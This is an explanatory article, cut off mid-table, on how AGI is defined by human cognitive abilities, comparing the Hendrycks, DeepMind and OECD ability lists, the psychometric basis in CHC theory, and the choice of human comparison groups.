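# Defining AGI by human cognitive abilities, and how the definition shapes claims of progress

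## What it means to define AGI by human cognition

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the common definition of AGI as a hypothetical system at or above human level on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. People who use the term agree on little beyond that. A cognitive definition uses psychology to list the mental abilities that make up human thinking, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and a system counts as AGI when it matches people across the list. Other definitions are based on the paid work a system can do, how efficiently it learns, or the range of goals it can reach.

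The same system can count as AGI under one definition and fall short under another. In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text). That year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford published an essay announcing that AGI had arrived. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, they argued this because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Two years later, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-4 against a cognitive definition and scored it at 27%, where 100% means AGI.

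The two sides may agree on the facts about GPT-4 and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Agüera y Arcas treats generality as separate from level of intelligence, so a barely articulate system can still be general. Hendrycks and colleagues require both breadth and depth, including in abilities where GPT-4 scored zero, such as storing new long-term memories.

This ambiguity carries over to claims of progress. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, replied the same day that success on a test with AGI in its name is not proof of AGI (Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). Better test results cannot settle this kind of argument until both sides agree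 on what the results are supposed to show.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess a stylised claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions that count task performance, but not under those built on human ability tests or on skill learning. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is an illustration rather than an empirical result. It is still useful because the definitions lead to different conclusions even when everyone accepts the same evidence.

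The definition of AGI has financial stakes. Fortune (2026) noted that several companies with a combined value above $1 trillion say they are racing toward AGI. Some critics think the companies like the term because a vague goal makes it easy to claim major progress.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. The paper warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could stand in for human intelligence in nearly "any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could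 replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle. This definition compared AI with both the human mind and human work, two comparisons that later authors separated.

Few people noticed. The name caught on through a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a few years later, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI, and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and says that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so". He was lukewarm about the phrase, which he complained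 lacked pizazz (MIRI, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, 2013), but he liked its echo of the "g factor", the general factor that psychologists associate with IQ tests.

In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used the term mainly for research that aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term. They asked for systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could solve varied problems and learn to handle new ones their makers did not know about when they built them. This description does not mention human performance or set a threshold.

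The researchers who took up the name were reacting to a field that had turned to single tasks such as chess. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term was meant to return the field to AI's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI then, heard it as a pejorative implying that everyone else's work was frivolous. Mitchell also says that older ideas of AGI included physical abilities. One proposed test had a machine walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. When robots kept failing at such tasks, she says, common definitions narrowed to cognitive ones.

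### What each definition counts as the achievement

Definitions that share the phrase "human-level" can still measure quite different things. Aguilera Briones usefully sorts them by what each one counts as the achievement.

Cognitive definitions of AGI measure a system against human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. Burnell and colleagues compare a system with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, and consider only what the system can accomplish, not how it does so. Neither group offers its measure as a forecast of jobs or growth, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

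The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A test of memory or perception cannot establish whether a system meets this definition. That requires evidence about work and a rule for whether "most" means most jobs, most hours or most pay. A system could meet the cognitive standard without meeting the economic one, or the reverse. A machine with an ordinary adult's full range of abilities might outperform few trained professionals. Conversely, a machine with a serious gap in its memory might still do most paid work if the work can be arranged around the gap. OpenAI's wording has also varied. *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission without defining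 AGI.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill of any sort. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty reflects how far new situations differ from the practised ones. If two systems have similar priors and get similar practice on tasks that nobody prepared them for, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

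The argument for this starts from chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and we can reasonably infer that they could learn much else. This inference fails for a machine, because its developers can give it skill through built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but that would not help it handle anything else. In Chollet's formal version, an intelligent system produces a "skill program", such as a program that plays one game and no longer learns, and intelligence belongs to the process that produced the program. Chollet treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, always relative to some range of tasks.

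The broadest definition comes from Legg again, this time with Marcus Hutter: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had already used the sentence in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, where they called it fairly mainstream. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

The agent is π, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(μ, π) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so simpler ones count more. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description gets about a millionth. No procedure can compute K in general, so real tests can only approximate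 the formula.

Nothing in Legg and Hutter's definition refers to people, and critics object to that as well as to the weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that favours simple environments. Chollet argues that a measure needs a definite range of tasks, and that the range of human tasks is the only one we can currently assess meaningfully. Legg and Hutter also thought it superfluous or wrong to include resource limits in the definition, whereas Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency. His view clearly counts against language models, which are trained on far more text than any person reads. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet.

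### Mental tests and the general factor

Cognitive definitions take their tools from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. A mental test is a set of tasks that everyone attempts under the same conditions and that examiners score by the same rule. Psychologists use the scores to estimate abilities that nobody can observe directly. For example, they estimate working memory from how well people repeat strings of digits backwards.

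Suppose that 500 adults take three tests: vocabulary, number series (find the next number) and mental rotation (decide whether two drawings show the same object from different angles). A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. At 1 they rise together along a perfect straight line, at 0 there is no such tendency, and below 0 the people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. Imagine these results:

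| | Vocabulary | Number series | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Number series | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Mental rotation | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real pattern. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's results on seemingly unrelated tests were correlated, and proposed that a single general factor, g, influenced all of them.

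Factor analysis is the mathematics for checking such an idea. It looks for a small number of unseen quantities, or factors, that would produce the correlations in the table. Assume one factor, and let a, b and c be the correlations of the three tests with it (their "loadings"). If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings:

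a × b = 0.56, a × c = 0.48, b × c = 0.42

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.64, so a is 0.8, b is 0.7 and c is 0.6. The square of a loading is the share of the variance in a test's scores that is associated with the factor: 64% for vocabulary, 49% for number series and 36% for mental rotation. The rest is specific to each test or is measurement error.

Fitting a single factor to three tests proves very little, because three equations in three unknowns usually have a solution. Ten tests give 45 correlations but only ten loadings, so a single factor can fail to fit. In practice, some groups of tests correlate with one another more than g alone would predict, and psychologists explain these clusters by placing broad abilities underneath g. A century of such analyses produced the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which Hendrycks and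 colleagues use.

Researchers dispute how much g explains. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan argues that the tests behind it reflect current cultural values and conditions, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik says there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". Chollet takes a milder position, based on a comparison with physical fitness. People's results in sprinting, swimming and sit-ups will correlate, so a general fitness factor will appear. That factor would be real, but it would not mean that the human body can function in every environment, such as the surface of Venus.

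The g factor describes differences among people. A psychologist who knows a person's vocabulary score can use it to make a fair guess at their other scores, but the same guess isn't justified for a machine. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 (2025) earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, a combination that would be very surprising in a healthy adult. A test based on a cognitive definition of AGI therefore has to measure each ability separately.

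### The five choices

Testing whether a system matches human cognition requires choosing the abilities to measure, the people to compare it with, the tests, the rule for combining results, and the pass mark. Changing any one of these choices can change whether the same system passes.

A definition of AGI based on human cognition must first specify which abilities to include, because a weakness in an ability that isn't listed can't count against a system. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues each list ten abilities, but their lists differ. The definition must then specify which humans to compare the system with. "A well-educated adult" describes a type of person. Burnell and colleagues instead propose recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and giving them the same tasks as the machine.

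Someone must then choose the tests and the conditions for running them. Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task that anyone can check by hand, without a fixed set of questions, while Burnell and colleagues want private questions that no system has seen in training. The conditions can matter as much as the questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark descended from Chollet's work, when run with the standard harness (the software that surrounds a model during a test), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness.

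The assessment of a system with uneven abilities depends on how its results are combined. If a system beats most people on nine abilities but fails badly on the tenth, its average may look excellent, yet it would not meet a standard that requires success on every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues add up ten equally weighted domains into one percentage, while Burnell and colleagues report the ten results separately as a profile.

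Hendrycks and colleagues set the pass mark for AGI at 100%. Burnell and colleagues describe two imaginary systems, one that beats the median person on all ten faculties and another that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, but they don't call either system AGI when describing them.

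## Which abilities count as general intelligence

The two lists of ten abilities come from different parts of psychology. Hendrycks and colleagues started from research on why some people do better than others on mental tests, while Burnell and colleagues started from research on how human thinking works in general. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published a third list, which it drew up with work in mind. All three lists are presented as covering the breadth of human ability, but they differ in much of what they include.

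### How psychologists built CHC theory

CHC theory joins two lines of work. The first began in the 1940s, when the psychologist Raymond Cattell split Spearman's g into fluid and crystallised intelligence. People use fluid intelligence on unfamiliar problems, while crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill they build up through schooling and experience. Cattell's student John Horn later added more abilities, including visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

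For his book *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results that other researchers had collected over the decades. He used factor analysis to identify narrow abilities, such as induction (finding the rule behind some examples) and associative memory (linking two unrelated things). People's scores on these narrow abilities also correlate, so he analysed them in the same way and found a handful of broad abilities. He then repeated the analysis on the broad abilities and found a single factor, g, which is the top of the theory's three layers. In the late 1990s Kevin McGrew, now a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, combined Carroll's theory with Cattell and Horn's.

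Horn and Carroll never agreed on whether g, the general factor at the top of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, is a real ability. Carroll thought it was, while Horn thought it was a by-product of the statistics. The theory does not settle the question.

Psychologists also dispute how much the broad abilities matter once g is accounted for. Suppose that a number-series test has a loading of 0.8 on fluid reasoning, and fluid reasoning has a loading of 0.9 on g. (These numbers are invented.) The test's loading on g is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Squaring the loadings, as before, gives the shares of variance:

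- fluid reasoning, including the part it shares with g: 0.8² = 64%
- g alone: 0.72² = 52%
- fluid reasoning as something separate from g: 64% − 52% = 12%

Gary Canivez and other critics of the theory argue that this last share is often too small to interpret, and that anyone reading a person's results should rely mainly on the overall score. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence". They refer readers to two critiques, Canivez and Eric Youngstrom's *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* (2019) and John Wasserman's *Deconstructing CHC* (2019), but don't discuss either one.

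Part of that validation is weaker than it looks, because a test designed to have a visual factor will usually turn out to have one. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that, from the late 1990s on, publishers revised almost all the major clinical intelligence tests along CHC lines, whether or not they said so.

The number of broad abilities keeps changing, which is a more awkward problem for a definition of AGI. In 2018 McGrew and Joel Schneider split long-term memory into two broad abilities, roughly storing information and retrieving it. Hendrycks and colleagues follow the split, so with working memory, three of their ten domains are memory. Under the older version of the theory, it would presumably have been two out of nine. With equal weights, memory's share of the total would then have been 22% instead of 30%, without any difference in human memory or in AI.

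### The ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each domain's 10% of the AGI Score among narrower abilities:

| Domain | Abilities and their weights |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2%, science 2%, social science 2%, history 2%, culture 2% |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters and words 1%, reading comprehension 3%, writing 3%, English usage 3% |
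| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2%, algebra 2%, geometry 2%, probability 2%, calculus 2% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction 4%, deduction 2%, theory of mind 2%, planning 1%, adaptation 1% |
| Working memory | Visual 4%, textual 2%, auditory 2%, cross-modal 2% |
| Long-term memory storage | Associative 4%, meaningful 3%, verbatim 3% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6%, avoiding hallucinations 4% |
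| Visual processing | Perception 4%, generating images and video 3%, visual reasoning 2%, spatial scanning 1% |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4%, voice 3%, phonetic coding 1%, rhythm 1%, musical judgement 1% |
| Speed | Ten tests at 1% each, from reading speed to reaction time |

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In the sample question, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the system must say whether she is likely to know about the mould. Adaptation means inferring a rule from feedback alone, as in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where a person sorts cards and is told only whether each choice was right. Hallucinations are made-up facts, which a system should avoid even when the question invites them. For example, the system should respond to a question about how Napoleon won his South African campaign by saying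 that he never fought one.

The domains come from CHC theory, but many of the narrower abilities don't look like anything on a human intelligence test. "Personalization adherence", for example, is the ability to remember a user's preferences and keep applying them without a reminder. That is a sensible requirement for a chatbot, and it shows that the definition is a free adaptation of the theory.

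The weights within domains are harder to defend than the equal weights between them. Planning counts for 1%, the same as "pointer fluency", the speed and accuracy with which a system moves a mouse pointer. Theory of mind counts for as much as calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the domains equally "to prioritize breadth" and that other schemes could be reasonable, but they give no comparable reason for weighting induction four times as heavily as planning.

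More of the list is social than the small weight on theory of mind suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that common sense includes some understanding of other people's feelings, and that describing a picture can mean recognising the emotion on a face. More generally, they accept that the domains overlap. Following a film takes vision, hearing and working memory, so a system with one weak ability can lose marks in several domains.

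### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues based the DeepMind taxonomy on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models, rather than on test scores alone. They describe it as a practical framework for evaluation and a starting point, and do not claim it is the definitive account of cognition.

Eight of the faculties are basic ones. Perception takes in information through the senses, and generation produces outputs, including text, speech, movements and computer commands. Attention means focusing on what matters for the task while still noticing the unexpected. Learning is acquiring knowledge and skills, memory is keeping them over time, and reasoning is drawing valid conclusions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control it, for example by judging how likely an answer is to be right. Executive functions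 keep behaviour directed at a goal. There are six of them in the taxonomy:

- setting and maintaining goals
- planning
- inhibitory control, or holding back a habitual response
- cognitive flexibility, or switching between tasks and ways of thinking
- resolving conflicts between goals or pieces of information
- working memory

The two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic ones. Solving a problem means understanding it, recalling what is relevant, breaking it into parts, planning, and carrying out the plan. A system might do well on each step in isolation and still fail to put them together, which is why the combination is tested separately. Social cognition includes theory of mind, reading facial expressions and tone of voice, and social skills such as cooperation and negotiation. The list also includes deception and persuasion, with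 a note that they could be harmful.

Burnell and colleagues aim to measure only what a system can do, so they assess memory by how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. They don't use psychologists' usual division into short-term and long-term stores, because those are mechanisms of the human brain and a machine may have nothing like them. Instead, they divide memory by content into facts, events, skills, and things to do later, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. They also include forgetting, since a memory full of outdated information is less useful.

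The same principle allows for abilities that people lack. A language model, for example, takes in text directly, without seeing it. Burnell and colleagues include this ability as "text perception" and say an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on the page.

The paper doesn't apply the principle everywhere. Its entry on reasoning adds that automatic pattern matching would not typically count, which is a rule about how a system gets its answers. A test of what systems can do would give the same mark to two systems that solve the same logic puzzles, even if one of them does it by matching patterns. The entry on "thought generation" has a similar difficulty, because thoughts are internal and, according to the paper, may be impossible to evaluate.

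Burnell and colleagues call their claim that these ten faculties are the important ones a hypothesis. They predict that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. They write that there are good theoretical reasons to expect this, but that researchers still have to show it. Tests are also lacking for half of the faculties. When Google DeepMind published the framework in March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where they thought the gap in testing was widest.

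### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after five years of work with more than 50 outside experts. It wanted policymakers to be able to compare AI with the abilities people use in their jobs. There are nine indicators, each a scale from 1 to 5. Level 1 stands for problems that AI solved long ago, such as the retrieval behind a Google search, and level 5 for performance that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings, which describe the best systems of November 2024:

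| Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|
| Language | Social interaction |
| Creativity | Problem solving |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Metacognition and critical thinking |
| Vision | Manipulation (handling objects) |
| | Robotic intelligence |

The narrow spread is partly a product of the method, as the OECD acknowledges. The experts assigned what AI had already achieved to the lower levels and what remained to the upper ones, so nearly all current AI was bound to be rated in the middle. Formal tests exist for only some of the abilities, and the rest rely on expert judgement.

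These are still the latest ratings, and they are too old to describe the systems of late 2026. They leave out even the reasoning models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3. In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. Its later *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed updating the indicators and linking them to jobs as the two priorities for that year. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, links them to jobs by comparing the level an occupation requires on each scale with the level AI has reached.

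The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine of its scales for rating AI could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. The ratings describe AI as a whole, not any one system. AI was rated at level 3 on creativity because of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games, while the language models of the time were typically at level 2. On problem solving, according to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, older programs that work by explicit logical rules were at level 2 and language models at level 1. Nine different machines could in principle each reach level 5 on a different scale, so a definition of AGI based on this benchmark would also have to require that a single system reach level 5 on all nine.

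### Where the lists differ

The table below shows where each list places the same abilities. Several of the differences are larger than the similar-sounding headings suggest.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | A domain (10%) | Part of memory | Part of knowledge, learning and memory |
| Reading and writing | A domain (10%) | Parts of perception and generation | Part of language |
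| Mathematics | A domain (10%) | Parts of reasoning and problem solving | Part of problem solving |
| Learning and memory | Three domains (30%) | Two faculties, with working memory under executive functions | Part of one scale |
| Planning | 1%, under reasoning | Part of executive functions | No scale of its own |
| Social ability | Theory of mind 2%, plus parts of other domains | A faculty | A scale |
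| Metacognition | No domain | A faculty | A scale, with critical thinking |
| Attention | No domain | A faculty | No scale |
| Movement | Left out, except moving a pointer (1%) | Part of generation | Two scales |
| Creativity | No domain | Left out | A scale |
| Speed | A domain (10%) | Left out | No scale |

Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics make up 30% of the AGI Score, and these are what a language model learns most readily from the books and websites in its training text. On the DeepMind list, knowing many facts helps with only one part of one faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore fairly generous to language models in those three domains, but they are severe on memory, where a model that can't store new memories gets no credit for a whole domain.

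DeepMind's list covers self-control and self-knowledge more directly than the list by Hendrycks and colleagues. A system that gets distracted, can't tell when a task is beyond its ability and handles people badly would score poorly on several DeepMind faculties (attention, metacognition, social cognition and perhaps executive functions). Hendrycks and colleagues don't score most of these faults separately. Their closest item to metacognition is the 4% for avoiding hallucinations, and attention appears only in their definitions of reasoning and working memory.

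This difference comes from how the lists were made. CHC theory records abilities on which people's test scores vary in a consistent way. That method can miss an ability essential to thinking if nearly all healthy adults have enough of it or if testers rarely measured it. Research on patients with brain injuries is better at finding such abilities because it shows what happens when one of them fails. This seems to favor the DeepMind approach for assessing a machine, which may lack something every adult has. But psychologists have decades of experience with tests of the CHC abilities, while Burnell and colleagues still need other people to build many of their tests.

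### What the lists leave out, and why

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This distinction is reasonable, but it isn't part of CHC, the theory they use. CHC theorists have proposed broad abilities for touch, smell and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues also apply the distinction inconsistently, since they give marks for the sound of a system's voice and for handling a mouse.

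Burnell and colleagues list motor control, the ability to control "a body or robotic actuators", alongside the ability to operate a computer. They mention touch, smell and the sense of temperature only briefly, saying that these senses would help a machine that cooks or works in a factory but that it is unclear how much they matter for intelligent behaviour. The OECD wanted to cover the abilities people use at work, so it had to include physical ones. Two of its nine scales cover robots and the handling of objects, and AI was at level 2 on both. By that standard, a system with no physical abilities could never qualify as AGI.

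The lists also disagree about speed, but for a different reason. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed depends partly on thinking, since a good strategy gets to the answer sooner. But it also depends on the hardware and the network connection, so a faster chip could raise a system's score without making it more intelligent. They would therefore record response times on every test rather than treat speed as a faculty. They still consider speed important, because a self-driving car has to spot a hazard in time, and an assistant that takes six hours to book a flight is too slow to be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed because CHC theory does. As a result, reaction times and similar tests together count for ten times as much as planning.

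Burnell and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about what creativity is. By a common definition, creative work is both new and good, but how good it is depends on the field and on who is judging. They prefer to measure creativity's ingredients, such as cognitive flexibility and knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues test one ingredient, the ability to produce many ideas quickly (all the uses of a pencil, for instance), and classify it as memory retrieval. The OECD's experience supports the concern about measuring creativity itself, because its creativity scale relies on expert judgement. Formal assessments, it says, are lacking. Its experts' example for level 3 is a program that plays board games, which is far from what most people mean by creativity.

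None of the lists counts a system's propensities as abilities. Propensities are what a system tends to do, rather than what it can do. They include whether it takes risks, how it deals with people, and how far it acts on human values. Burnell and colleagues say that studying propensities is critical for decisions about deployment, but beyond the scope of their paper. A system could therefore match people on all ten faculties in the paper and still be unsafe to use. Propensities also make scores harder to interpret. If a system gives up halfway through a long task, a tester may not be able to tell whether it lacks the ability or the persistence.

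The OECD considered going further than either group and drafted an indicator for consciousness, which it included in its technical report but left out of the published set.

### How the same advance would register

A developer might release a system that is much better at planning. Older systems could arrange a holiday, but this one can organise a six-month building project and revise the schedule when a supplier fails to deliver as agreed.

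Better planning would add at most one percentage point to the AGI Score, and probably nothing, because GPT-5 already had the full 1% for planning in 2025. The sample planning task is a 14-day trip to three European cities, with limited direct flights and a friend to meet on certain dates. Once a model has the full 1%, better planning can't raise its planning score, although it might help a little on other tasks.

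On the DeepMind list, the advance would appear under executive functions and again under problem solving, which relies heavily on planning. Its effect on either result would depend on how testers combine the abilities within a faculty, which Burnell and colleagues leave open. If testers averaged the six executive functions and weighted the ten faculties equally, planning as an executive function would make up 1.7% of the whole list, not much more than the 1% Hendrycks and colleagues give it. Planning is more visible on the DeepMind list because systems are compared with people. Burnell and colleagues want tests that reach the limits of human ability, so a system could keep rising through the human range long after it could plan a holiday.

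Ratings on the OECD's scales would change in steps. The experts kept problem solving at level 2, although some programs already planned deliveries better than any human, because those programs worked only in narrow fields. A planner that could take on varied problems described in ordinary language might reach level 3. If it could also run a robot through long tasks reliably, the robotic intelligence rating might rise too. The OECD says current robots can't perform multi-step tasks or work with people reliably, and that level 3 requires both.

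With better memory, an assistant that is told about the office filing system on Monday would still follow it three weeks later, without a reminder or rereading the conversation. If it could do the same with stories, films, lists and layouts, the AGI Score would rise by up to ten points, because GPT-5 scored zero in long-term memory storage, a domain that carries the same weight as mathematics.

Using the DeepMind list, the testers would first have to work out what had improved. The gain counts as learning if the older system never took in the filing system, and as memory if it took it in but lost it by Wednesday. The change in the memory result might also look small, because that faculty includes knowledge of the world, where language models were already strong. A combined memory result can therefore hide the weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues make visible.

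The OECD requires, among other things, learning step by step through interaction with the world for level 4 on knowledge, learning and memory, so the assistant might raise the rating on that scale by one level. It could also affect the language rating, because the OECD placed language models at the bottom edge of level 3 for language partly because they couldn't learn as they went along.

A fall in hallucinations would be even harder to track across the lists. Hendrycks and colleagues would award up to four points for it under memory retrieval. Burnell and colleagues would look for it in the accuracy of memory and in metacognition, where a system should know the limits of its knowledge. The OECD's scales are inconsistent, since systems learn to evaluate their knowledge critically at level 3 of metacognition, but the scale for knowledge, learning and memory puts the end of hallucinations at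 level 5. The OECD says that its expert groups differed on how hard the problem is, and that a later version may need to make the scales consistent.

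## Which humans set the standard

A list of abilities determines what to test, but no test result can show that a system is "human-level" until someone specifies which humans to compare it with. A system that can solve easy integrals is better at calculus than most adults but worse than most engineers. In *Position*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) find this ambiguity in the popular definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, since the definition leaves open the question "which people?"

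Researchers have proposed comparing AI with a well-educated adult, with a representative sample of adults, or with adults who have the skill being tested. The same system can seem much more or less capable depending on which group is chosen.

### A well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues want to test for abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not for "a superhuman aggregate" of what all such people know. But in discussing their method's limits, they write that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested dimensions, which is more than having a college degree. This second description excludes some well-educated people. A history graduate who has forgotten calculus and can't keep a beat, for example, would score below 100%.

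The pass marks for individual tests vary even more, because they come from many different exams, norms and benchmarks:

| Test | What earns full marks |
|---|---|
| Speed, and producing ideas quickly | Matching the average or typical well-educated adult |
| Science, social science, history | The top grade in two US Advanced Placement exams per area |
| Induction (Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test) | The 90th percentile; the 50th earns half marks |
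| Theory of mind | The human accuracy published for two benchmarks, 87.5% and 85.4% |
| Algebra and geometry | Solving problems from mathematics competitions |
| Remembering a set of 10–20 words | At least 90% correct after 48 hours |

The top Advanced Placement grade often corresponds to about the 80th percentile or better, but only among students who take the exam, most of whom have just spent a year studying the subject. Most well-educated adults would probably fail the word test unless they rehearsed. No unaided person could complete the part of the visual domain that requires short videos, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people often need tools to produce complicated images, but include the task because they consider it important to general intelligence "in the modern era".

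They also acknowledge that their examples are in English and culturally specific. In practice, the adult in the definition is someone who knows American exams and popular culture. They report no scores for people who took the whole battery, so nobody knows what share of well-educated adults would reach 100%.

### A representative sample

Burnell and colleagues would measure the comparison group directly. They want a sample wide enough to capture the full range of human ability, but they require an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the US) because many real situations call for knowledge learned in school. People and systems would get the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. A system's result on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

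They describe three possible profiles:

- A system below the median on one or more faculties shows "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in at least some real situations.
- A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, since no sample captures everything people can do.

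The illustration of the third profile sets a higher bar than the text, because it shows a system that beats the best score in the sample on every faculty. According to a footnote, the problem with using the best score is that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Unlike the 99th percentile, the maximum also depends on how many people take part. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 people will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A system could therefore lose its place above all humans just because the testers recruited more people.

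Requiring a secondary education excludes a large part of humanity. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the whole world population instead. It rates a question by the share of people who could answer it, on a logarithmic scale. If the base is 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred could answer is at level 2.

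No one has given these questions to a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the result. They give it a known group's performance, for example in an international school test, and ask it to adjust for differences in age, schooling, health and language. Their best methods predicted a full sample's results from a subgroup's with low error. That is encouraging, but it can't confirm the final step to the world population. It is also awkward to use a language model to estimate the human standard for judging language models. A world standard would usually be easier for AI to meet than one based on healthy, educated adults.

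### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues sort systems by performance and by generality. Narrow systems handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general ones handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples in their grid show how they judged the systems of 2023 and early 2024:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
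|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human work (Amazon Mechanical Turk) |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
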